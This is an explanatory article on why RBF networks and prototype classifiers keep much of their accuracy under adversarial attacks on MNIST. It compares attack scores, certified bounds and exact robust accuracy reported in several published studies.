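# Why classifiers never trained for robustness, such as RBF networks, can score well against attacks

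## Robust accuracy, attacks and RBF networks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the ten digits. With most machine-learned classifiers, someone who knows how the model computes its answer can often make it misread a digit by changing the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and call a classifier robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes. Robustness normally takes special training, but a few simple classifiers keep much of their accuracy under attack without it. Among them are radial basis function (RBF) networks, a design from the 1980s that compares an input with a small set of learned reference points. These models may be hard to fool, or the usual attacks may work poorly on them.

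### Perturbations and budgets

Researchers usually study such questions on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, and researchers divide the raw values by 255 so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. An image x is then a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. An adversarial perturbation η is another list of 784 numbers, which the attacker adds to x so that a classifier that labels x correctly mislabels x + η.

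Without a limit on the size of η, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could paint an 8 over a 3. Papers usually measure that size with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the 784 squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, and how much change a given ε allows depends on which norm is used. With an L2 budget of 1, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest alone, or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each, roughly nine of the 255 grey steps. An L∞ budget of 0.25 lets the attacker shift every pixel by a quarter of the range at once, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25 × 28 = 7.

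*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the definition that most work follows. For an image x that the model correctly puts in class c, an adversarial example is any image z that has valid pixel values, lies within distance ε of x, and receives its highest score for a class other than c. A single such z counts against the model, however rare it is among the valid images within ε of x.

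*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an explanation of why small changes matter that still serves as a first intuition. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs and its weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect grows with n. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so ε = 0.25 moves the sum by 196 times the average weight size. In the paper, this attack gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

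### How a gradient attack works

For nonlinear models, the attacker has to calculate the harmful direction. The calculation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an image with a known label. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

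The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. Next comes a small step uphill. If the step has carried the image outside the budget, the attacker projects it back. Under the L∞ norm, projection means cutting each pixel's total change down to ε. Under the L2 norm it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε while keeping its direction. Another cut keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats, often for a hundred steps. In symbols,

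x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + α·g(t) ],

where g is the gradient (or, for L∞ attacks, just the sign of each of its entries), α is the step size and P is the projection. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as projected gradient descent, or PGD, on the negative of the loss, which is why an uphill climb has "descent" in its name. The recipe of Goodfellow and his co-authors, the fast gradient sign method, is the same thing with a single step that spends the entire budget.

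A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the attack finds a misclassified image within the budget, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the model on it. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no such image, or the search may have missed it. The step size may have been poor, the gradients may have been uninformative (gradient masking), or the attack may have maximized the wrong loss. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, report an example of the last problem from their preliminary experiments. They had trained a network with an extra penalty on sensitivity to small changes and mistakenly left the penalty in the loss that the attack maximized, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

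PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and either queries the model and observes its outputs or uses adversarial examples made for another model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complain that authors have used such labels loosely, so it is worth checking what an attacker could do in each experiment. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the white-box setting is the most common one in evaluations because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and do what a black-box attacker does, but a particular gradient attack may fail where a search without gradients succeeds.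 Partly for this reason, AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein assembled, combines three gradient attacks with a black-box one that may query the model up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimal test for a new defence and explicitly declined to call it the ultimate attack.

### What the attack score bounds

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) uses the term "minimal adversarial perturbation" for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify a given image. Its size is r, which is 0 if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. A successful attack of size u shows that r is at most u, and a proof can show that r is greater than some value l. From r, u and l we get three measures of the model's robustness at budget ε.

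*Exact robust accuracy* is the share of test images with r greater than ε, so that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *Attack score*, which papers usually call empirical robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. *Certified robust accuracy* is the share for which somebody has a proof that r exceeds ε. Every image with a valid proof is robust, and every robust image survives every attack. Hence

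certified robust accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ attack score.

The ordering holds regardless of how good the attack or the proof is, as long as all three figures are for the same model, test images, norm and budget.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 images. A proof covers 20 of them, and an attack breaks 35, including any that the model misclassified without an attack. The other 45 are undecided because they have neither a proof nor a successful attack. The certified robust accuracy is 20%, the attack score is 65%, and the exact robust accuracy lies between them. A better attack that breaks ten of the undecided images would lower the attack score to 55%, and a sharper proof that covers five more would raise the certified robust accuracy to 25%. Neither would change the model or its exact robust accuracy.

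This is why Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe even attacks tailored to the model as giving "an upper bound of robustness". Computing r exactly, rather than bounding it, is often NP-complete for neural networks, which means that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. The problem can be easier for simpler models. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed how to compute the minimal perturbation exactly for one family of classifiers closely related to RBF networks.

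Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, should be reported with all of these figures. A program that labels every image "1" is useless, but no attack can change its output. Its clean accuracy and its exact robust accuracy are both about a tenth, at any budget.

### RBF networks and prototype classifiers

An RBF network is a layer of units that respond by distance, followed by weighted sums. Each unit stores a centre w, which on MNIST is itself a list of 784 numbers that one can display as an image. Its response to an input x is

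h(x) = exp(−‖x − w‖² / σ),

where ‖x − w‖ is the L2 distance between input and centre. The response is 1 when x coincides with w and falls towards 0 as x moves away in any direction. The temperature σ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of 10, a unit with σ = 58 responds with about 0.18, while a unit with σ = 5 responds with about two billionths.

The score of a class is a weighted sum of all the responses, with a separate set of weights for each class, and the class with the highest score wins. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, gave their RBF networks 20 centres, so that each class score had the form

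s(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v₂₀h₂₀(x).

They started every temperature at 58 and let gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss adjust centres, temperatures and weights together. They also tried a variant that used the distance in the exponent instead of the squared distance.

A prototype classifier is simpler than an RBF network. It stores examples, each with a class, and gives an input the class of the nearest one. Generalized Learning Vector Quantization (GLVQ) learns these examples by gradient descent. In an RBF network, centres don't belong to classes, and the nearest centre need not decide the outcome. Suppose the nearest centre responds with 0.5 and has a weight of 1 for the digit 3, while a more distant centre responds with 0.2 and has a weight of 5 for the digit 8. If nothing else contributes, the score is 0.5 for 3 and 1.0 for 8, so the network answers 8. This difference matters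 for proofs, because the regions of a nearest-prototype classifier have flat boundaries under the L2 norm, whereas a weighted sum of exponentials doesn't give such simple boundaries.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that RBF networks resist attack in the same paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. They attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.25 and measured an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for the linear classifier. They called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", but only in the sense that the network had low confidence in its wrong answers, averaging 1.2% against 60.6% on clean images. Robust accuracy doesn't take confidence into account, so by that measure the network failed on more than half of the images, even under a one-step attack.

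### The puzzle

Saralajew and his co-authors call a model "non-robustified" if it was trained without attacked images and without a loss designed to raise robustness. Their examples are the plain RBF network and the original version of Classification-by-Components (CBC), a constrained relative of the RBF network that also counts the absence of a pattern as evidence for a class. GLVQ is a less clear case. Its training uses no attacked images either, but its loss enlarges a margin between the nearest right and the nearest wrong prototype, and that margin happens to give a lower bound on r, so some robustness is to be expected. Training an RBF network with cross-entropy gives no such reason to expect robustness.

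Ordinary networks are expected to do poorly under attack. Khan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a linear output layer to a clean accuracy of about 98% on MNIST, and an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation needed an average L2 length of only 0.91 to change its answer. The RBF network of Saralajew and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and still scored 61.9% under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 1.0. They concede at the end of their paper that it is unclear why even non-robustified shallow models do so well. One explanation is that few images have an adversarial example within the budget, so the attack score is close to the exact robust accuracy. Another is that the adversarial examples exist but AutoAttack does not find them. In an appendix, the same researchers lean towards the first explanation, assuming that AutoAttack approximates true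 robustness well for shallow prototype models, but they could not compute a certificate for the plain RBF network to test this. Without one, the attack score shows only that the network's exact robust accuracy lies between 0 and 61.9%. Both explanations can be partly true of the same model on the same test set, since some images that survive the attack may have no adversarial example within the budget while others have one that the attack missed.

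## Attack scores of shallow models without robustness training

The RBF network's 61.9% comes from a larger set of experiments that Saralajew and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They mainly studied a new version of CBC whose decisions a person can follow, and included the plain RBF network, GLVQ and the original CBC as baselines. Every model used the same training images and number of reference points and was tested with the same attack, so one can compare the scores fairly directly.

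### The models and their training

Each model learned 20 reference points in pixel space. GLVQ reserves two for each digit, while in the RBF network and in CBC any class can use all 20. The researchers trained each model for 40 passes through the 60,000 training images, without adding shifted or rotated copies. After every update they clipped the reference points to keep them valid images. They repeated the training five times from random starting values and reported the mean and standard deviation on the test set.

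The models differ in how they turn distances into a decision and in what their training rewards. The RBF network has unrestricted weights and learns by cross-entropy. In the new CBC, the score of a class is a probability,

p(x) = Σₖ [ aₖhₖ(x) + bₖ(1 − hₖ(x)) ],

where hₖ is the response of unit k, just as in the RBF network. The weights aₖ and bₖ are never negative, and together they add up to 1. The weight aₖ counts the presence of pattern k as evidence for the class, and bₖ counts its absence. Collecting terms gives Σ(aₖ − bₖ)hₖ(x) + Σbₖ, so CBC is an RBF network with restricted weights and a constant term. Each digit has two such sets of weights, and the larger of its two probabilities counts. Training lowers the quantity

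max(0, p(wrong) − p(right) + 0.3),

where p(wrong) is the highest probability of any wrong digit. An image stops influencing the training once the right digit leads by 0.3, and perturbations play no part in the loss.

The original CBC also allows a pattern to contribute no evidence, then rescales the remaining evidence, so even a tiny amount can produce complete confidence. The researchers found that its training often ended in poor solutions, for example with several identical zeros among the 20 patterns. Robust CBC has the same form as the new CBC, but its training raises a proven lower bound on r, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, until the bound reaches 1.58.

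### What AutoAttack does

Saralajew and colleagues ran AutoAttack in its standard setting with L2 budgets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.58, the last a common choice for MNIST. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's four attacks to need no tuning by the user.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and check their progress at fixed points, first after 22 of 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and resume from the best image so far.

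One version maximizes cross-entropy, but the gradient of cross-entropy is close to 0 when a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1, and rounding can make it exactly 0. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a classifier of small colour photographs. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, but dividing all its logits (the raw class scores) by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions. The cross-entropy attack reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the full suite of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

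The other version therefore uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a right class y and a chosen wrong class t, it maximizes

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third largest and fourth largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. The attack runs nine times with a different target each time, which on MNIST covers every wrong digit.

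The remaining gradient attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, and it also tries nine target classes. Square Attack, the black-box attack, makes random changes to the image and uses the model's scores to keep those that bring it closer to an error.

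An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, so the suite can break more images than any single attack. One photograph classifier still labeled about 59%, 34%, 31% and 64% of the images correctly under the four attacks separately, and 29% under all four together.

Croce and Hein tested the AutoAttack suite on 49 deterministic models from papers that proposed defences. Square Attack was the strongest attack in the suite on at least eight of the nine MNIST models, all tested under L∞ budgets. It was the weakest on all six models tested under L2 budgets, all of which classified colour photographs. AutoAttack's strong record doesn't include L2 attacks on MNIST or shallow models with exponential units.

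### Scores at three budgets

The table gives the results for models that use squared distances and a separate temperature for each unit. All values are percentages of the test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack score, ε = 0.5 | Attack score, ε = 1.0 | Attack score, ε = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | 92.2 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 29.9 |
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 44.6 |
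| Original CBC | 81.8 | 72.9 | 62.0 | 46.9 |
| New CBC | 87.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 52.2 |
| Robust CBC | 87.8 | 77.4 | 62.8 | 45.3 |

The RBF network has the highest score at the smallest budget and the lowest at the largest. At ε = 1.0 it is still 2.3 points ahead of GLVQ, but at ε = 1.58 it is almost 15 points behind. The main text of the paper by Saralajew and colleagues reports only ε = 1.0 and leaves the other budgets to an appendix, so someone who read only the main text would think the RBF network was about as robust as the original CBC.

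The RBF network's lead over GLVQ at ε = 1.0 also depends on squaring the distance in the exponent. With the plain distance, the RBF network scored 57.0% and GLVQ 58.8%. The RBF network's deficit at ε = 1.58 is more stable. It appeared with both plain and squared distances, when all units shared one temperature, and in variants that replace each reference point with a flat 12-dimensional surface and measure the distance to that surface. In those variants, the RBF network fell from 80.0% at ε = 1.0 to 48.0% at 1.58, while GLVQ fell from 81.4% to 67.8%.

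A variant called RBF-norm has the same units and cross-entropy loss, but the weights of each class must be non-negative and add up to 1. Its clean accuracy is only 77.3%, yet it scores 43.4% at ε = 1.58, well above the unrestricted network. The unrestricted network's steep fall therefore seems to come from its unrestricted weights, or from what training does with them, and not simply from the exponential units.

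The fall in the score also shows that AutoAttack does not fail completely on the RBF network. If it did, the score would stay near 92% at every budget, but the suite finds adversarial examples within 1.58 for about 62 of every 100 test images. It may still have missed adversarial examples within 1.0 for the roughly 32 in 100 images that it breaks only at 1.58, and for the 30 in 100 that it never breaks.

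Surprisingly, the new CBC also outscores Robust CBC at all three budgets, by 5.3 points at ε = 1.0 and by 6.9 at 1.58. Robust CBC's special training did raise the certified robust accuracy at 1.0 from 0.2% to 15.2%. The researchers attribute its lower attack scores to the bound itself, which needs an additional approximation when the distances are squared and so gives the training a looser target. With plain distances and separate temperatures, the order reverses. Robust CBC then scores 61.3% at ε = 1.0 against 54.6% for the new CBC, some of whose patterns had drifted off during training. With plain distances and one shared temperature, the two are nearly equal, at 61.0% and 61.5%. In these experiments, training for provable robustness did not reliably raise the attack score.

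### Allowing for clean accuracy

An attack score can't exceed clean accuracy, so a model that misclassifies many unaltered images starts with a handicap. Dividing the attack score by the clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack:

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| GLVQ | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
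| Original CBC | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| New CBC | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Robust CBC | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The models barely differ at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1.0 the RBF network comes last, with 0.67 against 0.74 for GLVQ, even though its raw score was higher. Most of that raw lead came from images that GLVQ misclassifies even without an attack.

This correction is also flawed, because the two ratios refer to different images. The RBF network correctly classifies about 12 more images in every 100 than GLVQ does, and those extra images are probably difficult ones that lie close to a boundary. If the attack succeeds on all of them at ε = 1.0, and the RBF network also gets right every image that GLVQ gets right, then the RBF network withstands the attack on 61.9 / 80.5 = 0.77 of the images that both models classify correctly, slightly more than GLVQ's 0.74. The same assumptions at ε = 1.58 give 29.9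 / 80.5 = 0.37, still far below GLVQ's 0.55. So it's hard to say which model withstands the attack better at 1.0, but GLVQ clearly does at 1.58.

Even that result is based on attack scores. GLVQ is proven robust on only 14.0% of the test images at a perturbation size of 1.58, so its exact robust accuracy could be lower than the RBF network's.

### The explanations that the researchers rejected

Saralajew and colleagues looked for an explanation in CBC. They had noticed that training only to widen the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect classes also produced models with non-trivial robustness certificates, and they tested two possible reasons.

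One proposed explanation was that training makes the weights "crisp", meaning that each class puts all its weight on a single pattern. The probability of a class is then the response of one unit. If all units share a temperature, the nearest reference point decides the class, as in GLVQ. Widening the probability gap would then amount to widening GLVQ's margin, which is known to be a lower bound on r. But the researchers found that several models with non-trivial robustness did not have crisp weights, so crisp weights can't be the general explanation.

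The other idea, that a larger probability gap always means greater robustness, is false for single images. Suppose two classes have one unit each, both units respond with exp(−distance/σ), where σ is the temperature, and the input lies exactly on the centre of the correct class. If the centres are 2 apart, the boundary is halfway between them, so r is 1 for every σ, but the probability gap is about 0.98 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.10 for σ = 20. If the centres are only 0.2 apart and σ is 0.05, the gap is again about 0.98, but r is 0.1.

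The idea also failed on average over a dataset. The researchers created a dataset whose classes a flat boundary can separate and trained 1,000 models that all classified it perfectly. They ranked the models by average probability gap and by average robustness loss, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how often two rankings order a pair of models differently. The rankings did not match, and the researchers found further counterexamples on MNIST.

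These tests refute the claim that a larger gap always brings more robustness, but they don't show whether it tends to. The researchers give no value for the rank statistic, which would help to judge this. The robustness loss is also built from a lower bound on r rather than r itself, so a mismatch could be partly due to a loose bound. We can infer little from either idea about the plain RBF network, which has unrestricted weights and trains on cross-entropy.

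The same discussion ends with the remark that the "true robustness of our created models might be significantly higher". This must mean higher than the certified value, since the attack score is an upper limit. For Robust CBC at ε = 1.0, the exact robust accuracy lies between the certified 15.2% and the attack score of 62.8%. The researchers trust AutoAttack on such models and expect the true value to be near the upper end.

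### Ordinary networks on the same digits

Whether 61.9% is a good score depends on what an ordinary neural network would get, but no table in the AAAI study includes one. Khan and colleagues fooled a convolutional network with an average perturbation length of only 0.91, but that average doesn't give the share of images that survive a budget of 1.0. Controls at a similar L2 budget are available only from 2018 and 2019, before AutoAttack existed.

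Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked an ordinary convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 99.1%. They used gradient attacks, the same attacks with numerically estimated gradients, adversarial examples made for another model, random noise, and searches that see only the predicted label. An image counted as broken if any attack succeeded. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy fell to 8%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the class of the most similar training image and also has no robustness training, kept an accuracy of 53%, down from 96.9% on clean images. The direct gradient attacks did not apply to the nearest-neighbour classifier, so it faced a weaker test, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

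Schott and colleagues also warned that a ranking can depend on the budget, so they reported the median size of the smallest perturbation found. It was 1.1 for the network and 1.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. A median would have been useful for the RBF network and GLVQ too, because their ranking reverses between budgets of 1.0 and 1.58.

A year later, a control with prototype models gave quite different results. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) ran nine attacks with default settings on all 10,000 test images. Some attacks used gradients, and others used only the model's outputs. The following scores are for an L2 budget of 1.5, again with the best attack for each image.

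| Model in the 2019 study | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | none | 99 | 50 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83 | 49 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95 | 68 |
| GLVQ with tangent distance | 1 | 95 | 68 |
| GLVQ with tangent distance | 10 | 97 | 77 |
| GLVQ with a learned matrix | 1 | 88 | 3 |
| GLVQ with a learned matrix | 49 | 93 | 3 |

Here the ordinary network does as well as GLVQ with one prototype per class, and only the larger or more elaborate prototype models beat it. The RBF network's 29.9% at ε = 1.58 looks good compared with the ordinary network's 8%, but it would be a poor result if the right figure for an ordinary network were 50%.

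The 2019 convolutional network, unlike the 2018 one, had also trained on shifted and rotated digits, so part of the difference between 8% and 50% may be real. But both studies also attacked the robustly trained MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had released, apparently with the same weights. At the same budget, it scored 35% in 2018 and 52% in 2019. The Boundary attack, a search that uses only the predicted label, on its own reduced its accuracy to 37% in 2018 and 52% in 2019. The 2019 attacks were therefore probably weaker, and the 50% for the ordinary network is probably too high. I would give more weight to the 2018 figure, though it comes from one network and the attacks available at the time.

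Scores also depend on the norm used to limit the attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, GLVQ scored 2% with one prototype per class and 5% with 128, and the ordinary network scored 0%. This budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8.4, so the low scores don't contradict the L2 results. "Robust" here therefore refers to small L2 budgets, the only kind the AAAI study used.

The last two rows of the 2019 table are the hardest to explain by shallowness. The matrix version of GLVQ is shallow but scored 3%, although Saralajew and colleagues wrote in the AAAI study that "all shallow models" show good empirical robustness. The matrix version has no robustness training beyond the usual GLVQ margin, and with one prototype per class it classifies unaltered images better than ordinary GLVQ. The two models differ only in how they measure distance. Ordinary GLVQ compares an image x with a prototype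 w by ‖x − w‖, while the matrix version learns a matrix Ω along with the prototypes and uses ‖Ωx − Ωw‖.

In 2019 Saralajew and colleagues suggested that the matrix version enlarges its margin in the space Ω maps images into, rather than in pixel space. Training can make Ω ignore most directions in pixel space and keep the few that separate the digits best, which helps clean accuracy. In the extreme case where Ω keeps a single direction, two images 10 apart in pixel space may be only 1 apart along that direction, so a perturbation of length 1 covers the whole difference. Ordinary GLVQ can't ignore directions this way, because every pixel counts equally towards its distances. Each unit in the plain RBF network also treats pixels equally, but the network's unrestricted weights can still combine the units' responses so that a small change in distance changes the predicted class.

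## Exact robustness of nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers

Researchers can measure the robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier or ordinary GLVQ without attacks by calculating, for each test image, the size r of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Wang and colleagues worked out the method for nearest-neighbour classifiers in 2019. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein made it faster and added the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1. They found that a classifier with no training had an exact robust accuracy of 52.1% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5.

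### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose z is a correctly classified image, wᵢ is a prototype of its own class and wⱼ is a prototype of another class. If there are no other prototypes, the boundary consists of all points x that are equally far from both. Setting the squared distances equal gives

‖x‖² − 2⟨x, wᵢ⟩ + ‖wᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, wⱼ⟩ + ‖wⱼ‖²,

where ⟨x, w⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels. The ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves only constants and a weighted sum of the pixels of x. An equation of this kind describes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in 784 dimensions. The shortest path from z to the hyperplane runs parallel to the line through the two prototypes, and its length is

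r = (‖z − wⱼ‖² − ‖z − wᵢ‖²) / (2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

For example, if z is 5 away from the right prototype and 8 away from the wrong one, and the prototypes are 6 apart, then r = (64 − 25) / 12 = 3.25. No attack with a budget of 3.2 can succeed on this image.

The 3.25 is a distance along the line through the two prototypes. If the right prototype is at 0 and the wrong one is at 6, the boundary crosses the line at 3. The three distances put z at −0.25 along the line, so nearly all of its distance from the right prototype is perpendicular to the line. Moving z perpendicular to the line changes both squared distances by the same amount and doesn't affect the decision, so the attacker has to push z the full 3.25 along the line.

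An older and simpler calculation gives a much smaller number. In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020), Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann used the hypothesis margin, which is the largest radius within which every prototype can move, each in its own direction, without changing the class of the image. They proved that this margin equals half the difference between the two distances, here (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5. They also proved that it never exceeds r, because perturbing the image changes the distances in the same way as moving all prototypes together in the opposite direction, which the margin already allows for. The margin can be smaller than r because it also allows for prototypes moving in different directions, which no perturbation of the image can cause.

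The triangle inequality leads to the same bound. A perturbation of size s can lengthen the distance to the right prototype by at most s and shorten the distance to the wrong one by at most s, so it can close a gap of 3 only if s is at least 1.5. It can do both in full only when z lies on the straight line between the prototypes. In general, the exact distance is the hypothesis margin times the sum of the two distances, divided by the distance between the prototypes. In the example, this is 1.5 × 13 / 6 = 3.25. The margin is therefore a poor estimate for images that lie far from both prototypes when the prototypes are close to each other. For one MNIST model that Voráček and Hein tested, the bound averaged 0.39 over the test set, while the exact value averaged 1.99.

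### Thousands of prototypes

With several prototypes per class, an error occurs at any point that is closer to some wrong prototype than to every right one. For a single wrong prototype, these points form a region bounded by hyperplanes, one for each right prototype. The attacker can aim for any wrong prototype's region, but each added right prototype can shrink these regions. In the example, suppose the boundary between a second right prototype and the wrong one is 4 away from z. A perturbation of 3.25 no longer suffices, because the perturbed image is still closer to the second right prototype than to the wrong one. The attacker needs at least 4, and possibly more, because the image has to be beyond both boundaries at once.

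Finding the nearest point of such a region is a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities, including those that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum as a gradient attack can. Solving it for each wrong prototype and taking the smallest distance gives r.

On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier uses all 60,000 training images as prototypes, and about 54,000 of them belong to wrong classes for any given test image. Voráček and Hein avoid solving most of the quadratic programs by first computing a quick lower bound for each wrong prototype, the distance from z to a single hyperplane. They solve the quadratic program for the prototype with the smallest bound, then skip any prototype whose bound is larger than the best solution so far. Sometimes the bound is exact, because the nearest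 point on the hyperplane also satisfies all the other inequalities. In their model with 4,000 prototypes, this happened for about a third of the correctly classified images. The rest needed fewer than two quadratic programs each on average, out of a possible 3,600, and the calculation took about half a second per image.

The method is exact only for certain combinations of distance and norm. If the classifier compares images by L2 distance, the method can compute r exactly for L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations. If the classifier uses L∞ distance, computing r exactly is NP-hard, so Voráček and Hein computed bounds instead.

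### Exact results on MNIST

The table gives exact robust accuracies as percentages of the test images, for L2 budgets.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ε = 1.5 | ε = 1.58 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| GLVQ, 256 prototypes per class | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| PNPC, 400 prototypes per class | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |

The nearest-neighbour result is the most important one for models without robustness training. This classifier has no loss function and no learned parameters, so nothing could have rewarded robustness. Its exact robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5 is 52.1%, a figure that doesn't depend on any attack. At the same budget, the ordinary convolutional network that Schott and colleagues attacked has an exact robust accuracy of at most 8% on their test images. Weak attacks therefore cannot explain the difference of about 44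 points, and at least one model without robustness training resists small perturbations much better than an ordinary network.

In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used the hypothesis margin to certify the GLVQ model in the table as robust on 34.4% of images for a budget of 1.58. The exact figure is 67.1%, so the certificate was valid but missed almost half of the robust images.

PNPC ("provably robust nearest prototype classifier") is the version that Voráček and Hein trained for robustness. Its training directly raises a lower bound on r, averaged over the training images, and caps each image's contribution so that a few very safe ones can't dominate. PNPC is 5.9 points better than GLVQ at ε = 1.58 and 2.6 points better at ε = 2, though some of that may come from its larger number of prototypes. Explicit robustness training thus adds rather little to what GLVQ already achieves.

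GLVQ beats a network trained for provable robustness with BCP. At ε = 1.58, the network's certified robust accuracy was 47.9% and its attack score was 64.7%, so its exact robust accuracy is at least 2.4 points below GLVQ's 67.1%. Other comparisons are less clear. Voráček and Hein correctly write that PNPC outperforms all the deterministic methods they considered in certified robust accuracy, but this compares an exact value for PNPC with lower bounds for the networks. The best of those networks, GloRob, has a certificate of 62.8% and an attack score of 81.9%, so it could be more or less robust than PNPC.

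### What GLVQ's loss rewards

Whether GLVQ counts as a model without robustness training depends on how one regards its loss. For each training image, GLVQ lowers

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. With distances of 5 and 8 it is −3/13, or about −0.23. The numerator is −2 times the hypothesis margin, so training tends to enlarge a quantity that is a proven lower bound on r. GLVQ with squared distances works in much the same way, because d⁺² − d⁻² is just d⁺ − d⁻ multiplied by d⁺ + d⁻.

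The denominator weakens the connection, since training can also lower the loss by shrinking both distances. Voráček and Hein point out that this rescaling prevents a direct reading of the loss in terms of robust accuracy. The rescaling does little harm in practice. Saralajew and colleagues compared the GLVQ loss with one that explicitly penalizes any image whose hypothesis margin is below a chosen ε. On MNIST with L∞ distances, the GLVQ loss often gave higher certified robust accuracy, at almost all budgets. It is therefore hard to call training with the GLVQ loss non-robust, even if its inventors wanted only better classification.

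The same 2020 experiments tested Robust Soft Learning Vector Quantization (RSLVQ), whose name doesn't refer to robustness against adversarial attacks. RSLVQ also has prototypes with fixed classes, but it adds up exp(−d²) over the prototypes of each class, divides by the total to get a probability, and trains with cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for GLVQ with the same number of prototypes. But under a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3, RSLVQ scored 0% and GLVQ 83.6%. A successful attack proves that the classifier isn't robust on that input, so RSLVQ's exact robust accuracy at that budget is also 0%.

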